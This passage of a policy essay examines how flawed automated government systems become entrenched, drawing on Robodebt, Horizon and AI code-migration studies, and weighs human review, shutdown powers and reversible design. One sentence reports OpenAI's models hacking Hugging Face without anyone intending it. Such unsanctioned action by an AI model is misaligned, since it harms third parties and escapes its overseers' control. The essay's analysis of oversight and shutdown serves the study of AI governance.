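One argument against entrenchment is that the authorities eventually reversed course in all three cases. Courts ruled against two governments' methods and against the Post Office, parliaments quashed convictions, and a cabinet resigned. Compensation has also kept improving. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, because the 2021 settlement didn't account for what the royal commission later found. In Britain, the Post Office and the government had settled 87 percent of Horizon claims by October 2026 (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*).

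Elections did less than courts to correct these flaws. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch prime minister's party came first again two months after the cabinet resigned. Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had lost their job over Robodebt. But elections can help indirectly. Shorten's party won power in 2022 and set up the royal commission, which the government that ran Robodebt might not have done.

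These successes may not carry over to the benefits case, because the victims of all three scandals were easy to identify. Each had received a demand for a particular sum, so they knew something had happened to them and could find others with the same problem. The claimants who gave up on the paperwork received no such demand, and they would also have to prove that they would have qualified if they had continued.

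The authorities could also go back to an earlier or simpler procedure. Australian officials already knew how to work from payslips, and Dutch officials knew how to recover a partial overpayment. Horizon fits less well, because the Post Office never returned to its old accounting methods. But courts could stop treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as proof of a real loss without anyone replacing the software.

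These cases are famous because people exposed them, so they can't show how often similar flaws remain hidden. Another Australian error went unrecognized for about three decades.

### When parliament made the error lawful

Australian officials often needed to know in which fortnight a person on benefits had earned income. If the payslip didn't match the fortnight, they spread the income over two or more fortnights, although the law didn't allow this. The practice, known as income apportionment, dates back to at least 1991. It may have affected debts of A$4.4 billion owed by more than 3 million people, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing on the bill that dealt with it, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025).

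The practice seems to have ended largely by accident, when new rules in December 2020 made it simpler to report income. The government had first learned of the problem only weeks earlier, from questions in a Senate hearing. The new rules made it easy to correct future payments, but old ones were still hard to correct. The median debt was A$330, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025), and officials finalized 83 cases in one five-month period. At that rate, the 5.3 million debts would have taken more than 26,000 years. Officials had paused much of the work while the courts considered how to recalculate debts, but even at a thousand times that rate, the work would have taken 26 years. When the government tested samples of old cases, it could recalculate only a minority of them.

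In December 2025 parliament made the old calculations valid retroactively, but excluded Robodebt. It also created a compensation scheme and waived about 1.2 million small debts that officials had not yet finalized. This may have been reasonable. The government said that recalculation rarely changed a debt by much, and that redoing every calculation would take billions of dollars away from services. But some people did lose. In one internal sample, officials had overcharged 64 percent of people and undercharged 29 percent.

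A weaker part of the government's defense was its claim, in the impact analysis, that the method must have been reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". But an unreasonable method would also go unnoticed if its flaw were hard to see, and the exit rate could go unchallenged for the same reason.

The Australian case is closer to entrenchment than any of the three scandals. Officials knew about the error and had full legal authority over it, but they couldn't reconstruct what each person should have received. The ministry in the benefits case had a similar problem because it never recorded why people stopped claiming. By year eleven it could change the definition for future claimants but couldn't work out what it owed earlier ones.

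Australia's child support system shows that real authority can also protect people from a flawed law. In 2018 parliament changed the rules on when a new care arrangement takes effect. The change accidentally entitled some parents who cared for their child less than 35 percent of the time to payments from the parent who did most of the caring. Services Australia, the agency that runs the system, noticed the error in 2019 and decided not to apply the rule because it expected people to find the results unfair and nonsensical. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026) describes four failed attempts to prepare an amendment before a bill reached parliament in February 2026.

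Hardly anyone defended the 2018 mistake, and a short amendment was enough to fix it, but the fix still took seven years. The agency was ignoring the law and didn't tell its minister until September 2025. Ignoring the law probably spared many parents absurd bills, which averaged about A$560 across 10,000 cases, but it also meant unelected officials had decided which law to follow. By November 2025 the agency had recorded 144 issues where its practices might not comply with the law.

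### Whether a human reviewer would notice

Many governments try to keep real authority with people by requiring a person to review an automated system's recommendations. This works only if reviewers notice mistakes. They may miss them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook problems that the system doesn't flag.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. Experts make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists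 were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Language models can mislead trained users too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received language model advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A long, well-written justification for a draft law could similarly make a parliamentary committee more confident in the draft than its quality warrants.

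But people may not trust machines more than they trust other advisers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more often than the same advice from a human expert. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior defers to anyone who seems better informed. For instance, Kingsland's council approved an ordinance without knowing who had written it.

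Human review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used much weaker systems than those available in late 2026, so reviewers who overrule a current model on a routine case may often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

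Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader criticism. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Worse, a promise of human review can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who approved its output. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works.

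Green's criticism is persuasive for staff who approve cases one at a time, especially when the objective is flawed. In all these experiments, the reviewer could in principle have found the right answer in the case itself. But when the mistake is in the definition, a caseworker who checks whether a household has been off benefits for twelve months will find that the software is correct, and even a perfect reviewer would approve every file.

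Slow human work can limit the damage a flaw does. Before Robodebt, Australian staff looked into about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. Automation reportedly raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. The judges who ended the scandals were human reviewers too, but they had weeks to consider a case, and the claimants' lawyers had every reason to look for faults. Requiring a civil servant to approve each output provides neither the time nor anyone with a reason to look for faults.

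### A power that is expensive to use

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how repeated delegation could lead to nominal human rule, in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. Each choice to rely on an automated system might be reasonable, but together these choices could weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. On this account, people stay in control only if they have a practical way to revise the arrangement.

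How much influence people have now is different from their chance of getting it back. Postmasters had almost no influence over Horizon in 2009, but they could still regain some through independent courts. Dependence on AI becomes much more dangerous if it weakens those outside institutions too, for example because judges and claimants' lawyers rely on the same models as the ministry.

Even when outside institutions work, dependence can keep a discredited system in service. Postmasters won their court case in 2019, but the Post Office had no other system ready to run its thousands of branches. It still uses a version of Horizon, and the inquiry's chair has questioned whether the current version is as reliable as people had assumed. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reported that an attempt to build a replacement in-house failed after costs rose and the project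 fell behind, and that Fujitsu might not be out until 2028. The Post Office has extended its 1999 agreement with the company to March 2027 to keep services running, and has warned that it may need another six to twelve months.

US lawmakers have proposed a formal power over AI that could run into the same difficulty. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

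Whether officials would use their power to shut down an AI system depends on what a shutdown would cost. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage and a shutdown would cause $10 billion in disruption. The shutdown is worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe with more than a 1 percent chance of happening. If hospitals, banks and benefits offices come to rely on the system and the disruption rises to $200 billion, the chance has to exceed 20 percent. Officials would have the same legal power but would need far stronger evidence to justify using it, and they might not get that evidence in time to prevent the catastrophe.

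The exit rate would never meet the bill's standard of catastrophic harm. Even if it did, shutting down the AI system that maintains the benefits software might stop payments to people in need, while the housing agency and the banks would still have the old definition in their own programs.

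## Whether AI makes old systems easier to undo

Each minister in the benefits case asked what it would cost to correct the definition of a settled household, then gave up after seeing the estimate. If AI agents could alter all nineteen systems in a week, the next minister might go ahead. The most serious objection to the argument as a whole is that AI may make laws and software so easy to change that few flaws last long, even if it also makes them more complicated.

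Cheaper repairs could also justify fixes that would otherwise come too late to be worth making. In the earlier model of a closing window, a fix in year ten cost 113 million and prevented only 40 million in harm. If AI cut that cost by 90 percent, to about 11 million, the fix would be worth making.

### Moving old code to a new language

Old software is a good test of the objection because banks and governments have struggled for decades to replace it. Much of it is written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. COBOL supports more than 40 percent of online banking systems, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*.

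The most detailed measurements involve a different old language, Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite 12 features of a shopping mall management program from Visual Basic 6 into a modern language. The agent made one attempt at each feature, without human feedback. Together, the 12 features took 59 minutes and cost $50.29.

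The researchers had listed 331 rules and database operations in the old code, and the new code preserved 70 percent of them. It preserved 92 percent for simple features and 47 percent for the two complex ones. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions. For instance, a purchase request in the old program could stay pending until the right people approved it, but the agent left that step out. It also tended to miss rules that weren't explicit in the code, such as a filter buried in a form.

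A single attempt without feedback is a harsh test, and Alves and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounds of human feedback significantly improved translations. Newer models still make many mistakes. In Vals AI's *Code Migration*, an outside evaluation that covers COBOL and modern languages, GPT-6 Astra had the top score of 67.7 percent, at about $44 per test. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that up to 84 percent of its translations from COBOL to Java were correct, but these were short exercises. COBOL from working systems is rarely public, as *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) points out, so researchers can't rigorously test the tools on the code that matters most.

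The Canadian province of Alberta has used AI on a much larger scale, mainly to find faults. About 50 agents searched 466 million lines of government code for security weaknesses in 20 hours, according to HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI* (2026). Most of the code had never had a systematic security review. Staff reviewed the results before the province fixed the weaknesses, and Alberta estimates that a human-led review could have taken more than six years and cost more than $2 billion (BetaKit, *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government*). The province has also replaced some old systems. Its technology minister, Nate Glubish, describes rebuilding two in-house after getting a quote for $54 million (Glubish, in *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”*), though a minister has an interest in presenting this as a success.

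A similar search could probably find the programs that use the definition of a settled household, but it wouldn't show that the definition is wrong. A search can detect security weaknesses because they follow known patterns, but it has no such pattern for recognizing that the exit rate is a flawed target.

Translation has the same limit. Researchers usually count a translation as correct if the new program behaves like the old one, so a perfect translation of the benefits software would still optimize for the exit rate. Important business rules sometimes exist only in the code, as OpenAI notes, so officials may have nothing but the old program to compare the new one with.

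### Cutting regulations in bulk

In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use AI to review their regulations. Vulcan Technologies, a new company, supplied the system, and the goal was to reduce regulation by one-third, according to McQue. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* explains that Vulcan gathers the state's regulations, statutes and court decisions in one database. AI agents then link each regulation to the law behind it and determine whether that law spells out the rule or leaves the choice to an agency. They might find, for example, that an agency is charging a $300 fine under a repealed rule when the current statute sets it at $200.

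Virginia had removed or streamlined 26.8 percent of its regulatory requirements before the AI review, so that figure does not measure the effect of Vulcan's system. Neither Route Fifty nor McQue reports that the state removed any rule because of the AI review. In October 2026, a report called for more expertise to regulate AI use within Virginia's government (Dickens, 2026).

Comparing rules with statutes could still be useful. It might have caught Australia's income apportionment, which departed from the law for about three decades. But the benefits software follows its statute exactly, so the comparison would reveal no problem there. It would also flag the Australian agency's decision not to apply an absurd child support rule. An official who responded by enforcing the rule would have sent parents bills that parliament never intended.

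The Trump administration created the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending and regulation. In 2025, DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). The Treasury Department has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents needed to do so.

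The share of rules removed is itself a proxy, since counting rules is much easier than telling whether the remaining ones are better. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 regulations have a flawed objective. A tool that found all 50 would still have to remove 450 others to reach DOGE's target. Many of those might be harmless leftovers, but some would protect people.

Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a language model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but confirming that it is consistent with all of them is much harder. A claim that nobody needs a rule any longer is similarly hard to check, because it concerns everyone the rule affects. Agencies also need reasons that will stand up in court, including for repeals like the one at issue in the 1983 airbag case.

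### A proof that became 200 times shorter

In mathematics, people replaced a very long AI-written text within days and lost nothing they needed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

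Alpöge expected a massive simplification. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this shorter version proves exactly the same statements, and six checking programs accepted it.

Nobody had to read 17 million lines to make the replacement safe. A map of the files, pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the rest only support it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked the first version. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof was of that exact statement, and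 several other programs confirmed that it was valid.

Comprehension debt didn't prevent the replacement either. On November 22, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide to the argument that still relied on thirteen claims it didn't prove, but the short version appeared three days later.

People do have to read the statement, because no machine can confirm that it means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

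Most laws and organizations have no exact statement of their purpose. The ministers in the benefits case wanted to help people return to steady work, but a program can't test whether that has happened until someone decides how much work counts as steady, for how long, and what to do about people who retire or fall ill. Members of parliament would disagree about the answers. Some parts of government are specified more exactly. A pension formula, for example, fixes each payment from a person's age and contributions, so an agency could replace the software behind it and check that every payment stayed the same.

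A specification can be exact and still wrong, as one built around the exit rate would be. Mathematicians who build on the Riemann hypothesis need only the theorem, so a new proof doesn't disturb their work. The nineteen other systems use the flawed definition itself, so changing it would affect them.

### Whether rewriting adds new flaws

One reply to the objection is that cheap rewriting will create flaws as fast as it removes them. Suppose a system has 1,000 rules, of which 50 are flawed. Each rewrite corrects a share p of the flawed rules and damages a share q of the sound ones. After repeated rewrites, the flawed share of all rules settles at

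q / (p + q)

If p is 80 percent and q is 2 percent, the number of flawed rules falls from 50 to about 24. If q is instead 30 percent, which is the share of rules and operations that Claude lost in the shopping mall program, the number rises to about 273.

Better models and human feedback should reduce q, so this reply is getting weaker. A ministry can also correct one definition without rewriting everything else. Even when rewriting adds many flaws, most don't last. With p at 80 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the original flaws would survive three rewrites. The public would face a changing set of mistakes, which could do a lot of harm but wouldn't be entrenchment.

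The exception is a rewrite that tries to copy the old system's behavior. In that case, p is close to zero for flawed objectives, and the exit rate could remain after any number of such rewrites.

### Whether a second model would notice

Governments may ask one AI system to check another's repairs. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with four older language models, which translated 319 small COBOL programs into C and then repaired their mistakes. When the models wrote their own tests to guide the repairs, the repaired programs passed 49 to 55 percent of a separate set of checks. They passed 59 to 66 percent when the tests came from symbolic execution, a method that works through the possible paths in a program. Both kinds of tests ran about the same amount of code, but the models mostly chose ordinary inputs, while symbolic execution found the unusual ones that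 break programs.

In some of its analysis of public spending, Alberta has a second AI agent repeat the work from scratch, and a person looks at the result only if the two agents disagree (Glubish, in *Alberta Built Open-Source AI Tools to Help Canadians Follow Public Money*). Suppose each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and both are wrong on 5 percent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, as models did on one set of exam questions, 3 percent of all findings would be wrong and nobody would review them, which is still much better than the 10 percent expected from a single agent with no review.

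A second model helps a good deal with plain errors, even if it shares some of the first one's weaknesses. It helps much less with a flawed objective, because two models that use the same definition will agree. To find the flaw, the second model would need different information, such as the incomes that the university team traced in year eleven. AI could make this check much easier, but someone would have to ask for it and give the model access to the records.

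### Costs that AI doesn't lower

Changing software is only part of the cost of a correction. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) argues that, even in computing, translating code is not the same as modernizing a platform. Thomas writes on behalf of IBM, which sells the machines that run much of the world's COBOL. Suppose software accounts for 60 percent of the cost of correcting the benefits definition, and the rest goes to reopening files, compensating people and running two definitions side by side. If AI cut the software cost by 90 percent, the total would fall by 54 percent. AI could speed up some of the other work too, but it can't recover records that the ministry never kept.

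People who benefit from a flaw can also block an easy repair. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, though the change was easy. Vulcan's co-founder Tanner Jones sells a technical remedy, but he also blames incentives. He told Route Fifty that agencies want a bigger body of regulations so that they can ask for more staff and money. In the benefits case, the banks would still want their data even if the software were easy to change.

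This reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, but its force varies from case to case. After losing in court, the Post Office had good reason to replace Horizon but failed to build a new system, and better coding agents might have helped it succeed. The ministers in the benefits case were worried about both the cost and the next election. If AI made the alterations cheap, they would have to defend the delay on other grounds.

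## Designing laws and systems that can be reversed

Even if AI made software changes nearly free, the ministers in the benefits case would still lack the records they needed and have no reason to act before an election. The people who adopt a system can prevent some of these problems by planning from the start for someone to undo it. This usually makes the system slightly less useful when nothing is wrong with it, so they need some idea of how much reversibility is worth.

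### What the option to stop is worth

Economists first studied this question in decisions about land. A government can preserve a valley now and still dam it later, but it can't bring the valley back once it has built the dam. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that preservation has an extra value, called *quasi-option value*, if the government may learn more before it has to decide. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. According to the OECD, quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

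Suppose a government is choosing between two systems that would run for ten years. The irreversible one yields 10 units of benefit a year, and the reversible one yields 9. If a flaw appears after the first year, the irreversible system yields −30 a year from then on, while officials switch off the reversible one.

| | Irreversible system | Reversible system |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 100 | 90 |
| Flaw after year one | 10 − (9 × 30) = −260 | 9 |

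If p is the chance of a flaw, the irreversible system is worth 100 − 360p on average and the reversible one is worth 90 − 81p. The reversible system is therefore better when the chance of a flaw exceeds about 3.6 percent.

This assumes that officials will use the switch. Suppose they do so with probability u, and that a flawed reversible system yields −31 a year if they leave it running. The condition becomes

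p × u > 10/279

If officials would switch off only one flawed system in four, reversibility is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw exceeds about 14 percent. If they would never switch one off, the government gives up 1 a year and gains nothing. Slow discovery also raises the threshold, from 3.6 to 6.5 percent if officials always use the switch but take four years to notice the harm.

A ministry learns what a benefits system does mostly by running it, so postponing a reform would teach it little. It would learn more by trying the new system in a few towns, recording why people there stop claiming, and keeping the old system everywhere else. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed instead that information arrives with time, whatever the government decides.

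### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, a law stays in force if legislators do nothing, which is how the definition of a settled household survived. With a ten-year clause, someone would have had to introduce a bill to keep the definition. The first renewal vote would have come in year ten, a year before the university team found the flaw, and the second in year twenty.

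Texas has used this method since 1977. The state reviews most of its agencies about every twelve years. Each agency evaluates itself, and staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission examine it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and recommends changes. By the early 2020s, the legislature had abolished about 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 more to other bodies.

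The Texas process covers roughly 130 agencies, so on average fewer than 2 percent ended each year. Lewis found a rate of 3.9 percent for federal agencies, which mostly had no expiry date. The two groups are too different for a fair comparison, but an expiry date doesn't guarantee that an agency will end soon. Reviews lead legislators to change agencies more often than to abolish them. By the commission's own count, the legislature has adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations since 2001, though it might have made some of those changes anyway.

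Kearney (1990), in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience*, found that 36 states had adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981 and that about a dozen of them had since repealed or suspended those laws.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is a more encouraging case in some ways. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two. One of those two, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed it several times while most Americans didn't know that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk.

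Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked the program's existence in 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on another renewal, and the expanded power expired. It took a leak to expose the program, but the expiry dates then forced its supporters to win a new vote. Opponents of the 14 permanent provisions lacked this advantage, because those provisions stayed in force without one.

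### When renewal becomes routine

Legislators can also renew a law without reconsidering it. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In 2003, Australia's parliament created a power to question and detain people in terrorism investigations, with a three-year limit, and in 2006 it extended the power by ten years. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, concluded that sunset clauses had done little to make parliament reconsider the laws.

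Putting an expiry date on every AI-written provision would leave reviewers less time for the most important ones. If a country had 3,200 such provisions and each expired after ten years, an average of 320 would come up for renewal every year. A committee with 800 hours a year for the task could spend two and a half hours on each. If it reviewed only the 20 that other laws and systems depend on most, it could spend 40 hours on each.

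A government might have AI do the review instead. An AI system asked whether the benefits law had met its target could correctly report that the exit rate had risen from 60 to 68 percent and recommend renewal. The review would repeat the law's mistake, and its speed would make it easier for parliament to renew the law without serious debate.

Parliament could guard against this by writing the test for renewal into the original law, before anyone has an interest in the result. For example, the law could require an independent body to trace 500 randomly chosen people a year after they stopped claiming. Before the reform, about 42 of the 500 would have given up while still in need. Two years after it, about 81 would have, a difference too large to be due to chance. The ministry would have learned this nine years earlier, while few other systems used the definition.

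### Replacing one part at a time

A modular design keeps most changes inside one part of a system, much as Simon's insulated rooms limit the flow of heat. Other parts rely only on a stable *interface*, an agreed way to request and receive information, so engineers can rebuild what lies behind it. At the benefits ministry, the flawed definition was part of the interface, so correcting it could affect every part that relied on it.

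The ministry could have shared simpler facts, such as the date of a household's last payment, and let the housing agency and the banks decide what those facts meant. Alternatively, it could have numbered each version of the definition, given each one an end date and registered everyone who used it. When it discovered the flaw, it could then have published version two and given registered users a year to switch. The register would also have shown what relied on the definition, although it might have missed uses by anyone who got the data from a registered user.

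For old software, engineers often use the *strangler fig* method, which the programmer Martin Fowler named in 2004 after trees that grow around a host and gradually replace it. It works in stages:

1. Engineers put a program in front of the old system that receives every request and passes it on.
2. They rebuild one function, such as changes of address, and send a small share of those requests to the new version.
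3. If the results are good, they send the rest. Otherwise, they direct the requests back to the old system, a step called *rollback*.
4. They repeat this for each function until the old system has nothing left to do.

The alternative is to replace everything at once. The British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over one weekend in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts, some for weeks.

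Replacing a system in stages makes technical failures smaller, but it would preserve the exit rate, just as translating the old code would, unless someone asked what the exit rate was for. Rollback restores only software and data, not what people have lost in the meantime.

Modularity makes a system somewhat slower. A call within one program takes nanoseconds, whereas a request to another machine in the same data center takes about half a millisecond. A decision that needs 200 such requests in a row therefore takes a tenth of a second longer, which matters to a stock exchange but not to a benefits office.

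The coordination costs are larger. If adapting each of the nineteen systems to a new version of the definition cost 200,000 every five years, the total would be 3.8 million each time, even when nothing was wrong. Staged replacement also means paying for two systems at once, and a government that gives up halfway may have to keep both. The interface becomes hard to change because everyone relies on it, so its designers should build as few judgments into it as they can.

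### Ways to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to a declining organization. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. Exit can weaken voice if the people most likely to complain leave first. Hirschman developed the idea after observing that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient even though customers could send their goods by truck.

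People who need hardship benefits can't take their claim to a rival ministry, and the software in the benefits case counted their leaving as a success. They therefore depend on being able to object, through appeals, courts and groups that speak for them. Being able to leave is more useful to the ministry, which may want to drop a supplier.

*Data portability* lets customers move their data to another system in a form it can use. Interoperability duties go further by requiring rival systems to work together, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does for the largest messaging services. If the two standards in the earlier example had to work together, a person who switched alone to the better one would keep their fellow users. They would get 24 instead of 14 and wouldn't need to wait for anyone else to switch.

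An agency also needs a way to keep working after it switches an AI system off. It could, for example, keep enough caseworkers to handle a random 5 percent of claims by hand, and have them run one office without AI twice a year. The caseworkers would stay in practice and might notice claimants giving up over paperwork. The agency would learn how long it could manage without the software.

Keeping a fallback would be expensive, and some claimants might get slower or less accurate decisions than the software would have given them. But a fallback makes a legal power to stop a system easier to use. In the earlier shutdown example, if a fallback cut the disruption from $200 billion to $50 billion, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify a shutdown, instead of 20 percent.

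### What the US procurement clause provides

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, has put some of these ideas into a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's agreements. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulations and plans a formal rulemaking later.

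Before replacing or withdrawing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old model and its successor side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The government can also run its own tests on the system while its staff use it. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that if another company decides when to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access.

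Thirty days is long enough to compare two models on prepared cases but too short to see whether claimants give up. The tests also inherit any flaw in the agency's objective, so a ministry that tested for a high exit rate would prefer whichever model drove more people away.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor has to pay no more than 25 percent of the order's value toward removing the system. On a $10 million order with $6 million in removal costs, the agency would pay at least $3.5 million. If the contractor built a flawed objective into the system because the agency ordered it, the contractor may not have broken the terms, and the agency could have to pay the full $6 million.

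GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an early draft from March 2026, would have required suppliers to use open formats and let agencies export all their data in a form complete enough to rebuild it in another system. These portability terms followed a White House budget office memo against vendor lock-in, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. But the draft let an agency and a contractor revise the terms for any order, so an agency in a hurry could have given them up in negotiations.

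Neither Will nor Zava mentions an export duty in the final clause. The clause does require the contractor to delete the government's data and any model customized for it when a contract ends, unless the government says otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but without an export duty, an agency that hadn't made its own copy would lose what it needed to start again elsewhere.

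The March draft didn't require a staffed fallback either. A supplier's contract may be the wrong place for that requirement, since the agency has to employ the people. The final clause also generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally. A consultant could therefore draft a regulation with its own model and hand over the text, and the agency might have no right to test the model.

### Promises that need to last

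The main objection to making rules easier to reverse is that this would apply to good rules as well as bad ones. People rely on some laws because the next government will find them hard to change. Suppose a company could spend 100 on training centers for claimants and receive 15 a year for ten years, or 150 in total. If the government had a 20 percent chance of canceling the program each year after the first, the company would expect to receive only about 67 and wouldn't build the centers.

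Expiry dates also give power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the renewal as leverage for unrelated measures, including limits on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open. Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, argues that temporary tax breaks give politicians repeated opportunities to extract support from the groups that want them renewed. In the benefits case, the banks could afford to lobby at every renewal, unlike the claimants who had given up.

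A partial answer is to make a law's basic commitment hard to change but let the measures used to meet it be revised easily. Parliament could guarantee support to people in hardship indefinitely but have the exit-rate target expire every five years unless renewed. Payments would then continue even if legislators couldn't agree on a renewal. This wouldn't suit every rule, because some definitions determine who gets the money. A new definition of a settled household might take rent support from people who had planned on receiving it, so they would need notice and perhaps a transition period.

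Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last longer, so flexibility and durability can go together. This is reassuring about the survival of the whole document but less so about individual protections, because an easily amended constitution could survive while losing a protection that a minority depended on.

### Which steps the measures address

| Measure | Steps it addresses | Main weakness |
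|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause with an outcome test set in advance | Five and six, by forcing repeated decisions | Legislators can renew without looking |
| Small trial with the old system kept running | Three, by finding flaws before full adoption; also four | Some harms take years to appear |
| Numbered definitions and a register of users | Four, by limiting and recording dependents; also five | Users may pass the data on unrecorded |
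| Staged replacement and rollback | Five, by making changes cheaper and safer | Engineers may copy the flaw |
| Portability and interoperability | Four and six, by making rivals easier to adopt | A new supplier may use the same objective |
| Staffed fallback | Five, by making it practical to switch a system off | Costs money every year, so it is an easy budget cut |

These measures don't change how much law and code AI writes (step one) or how often that work contains a flawed objective (step two). A government could affect those only by limiting what it asks AI to write, setting targets more carefully, or getting developers to train models differently.

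The measures also do little to weaken the minister's motive for keeping the old definition, which is part of step five. Even with a tested fallback, a full register and a second version of the definition ready to publish, a minister who made the change would still see the reported exit rate fall shortly before an election. A sunset clause could force the minister to defend the old definition in parliament, but a majority that shared the minister's interest could still vote to keep it.
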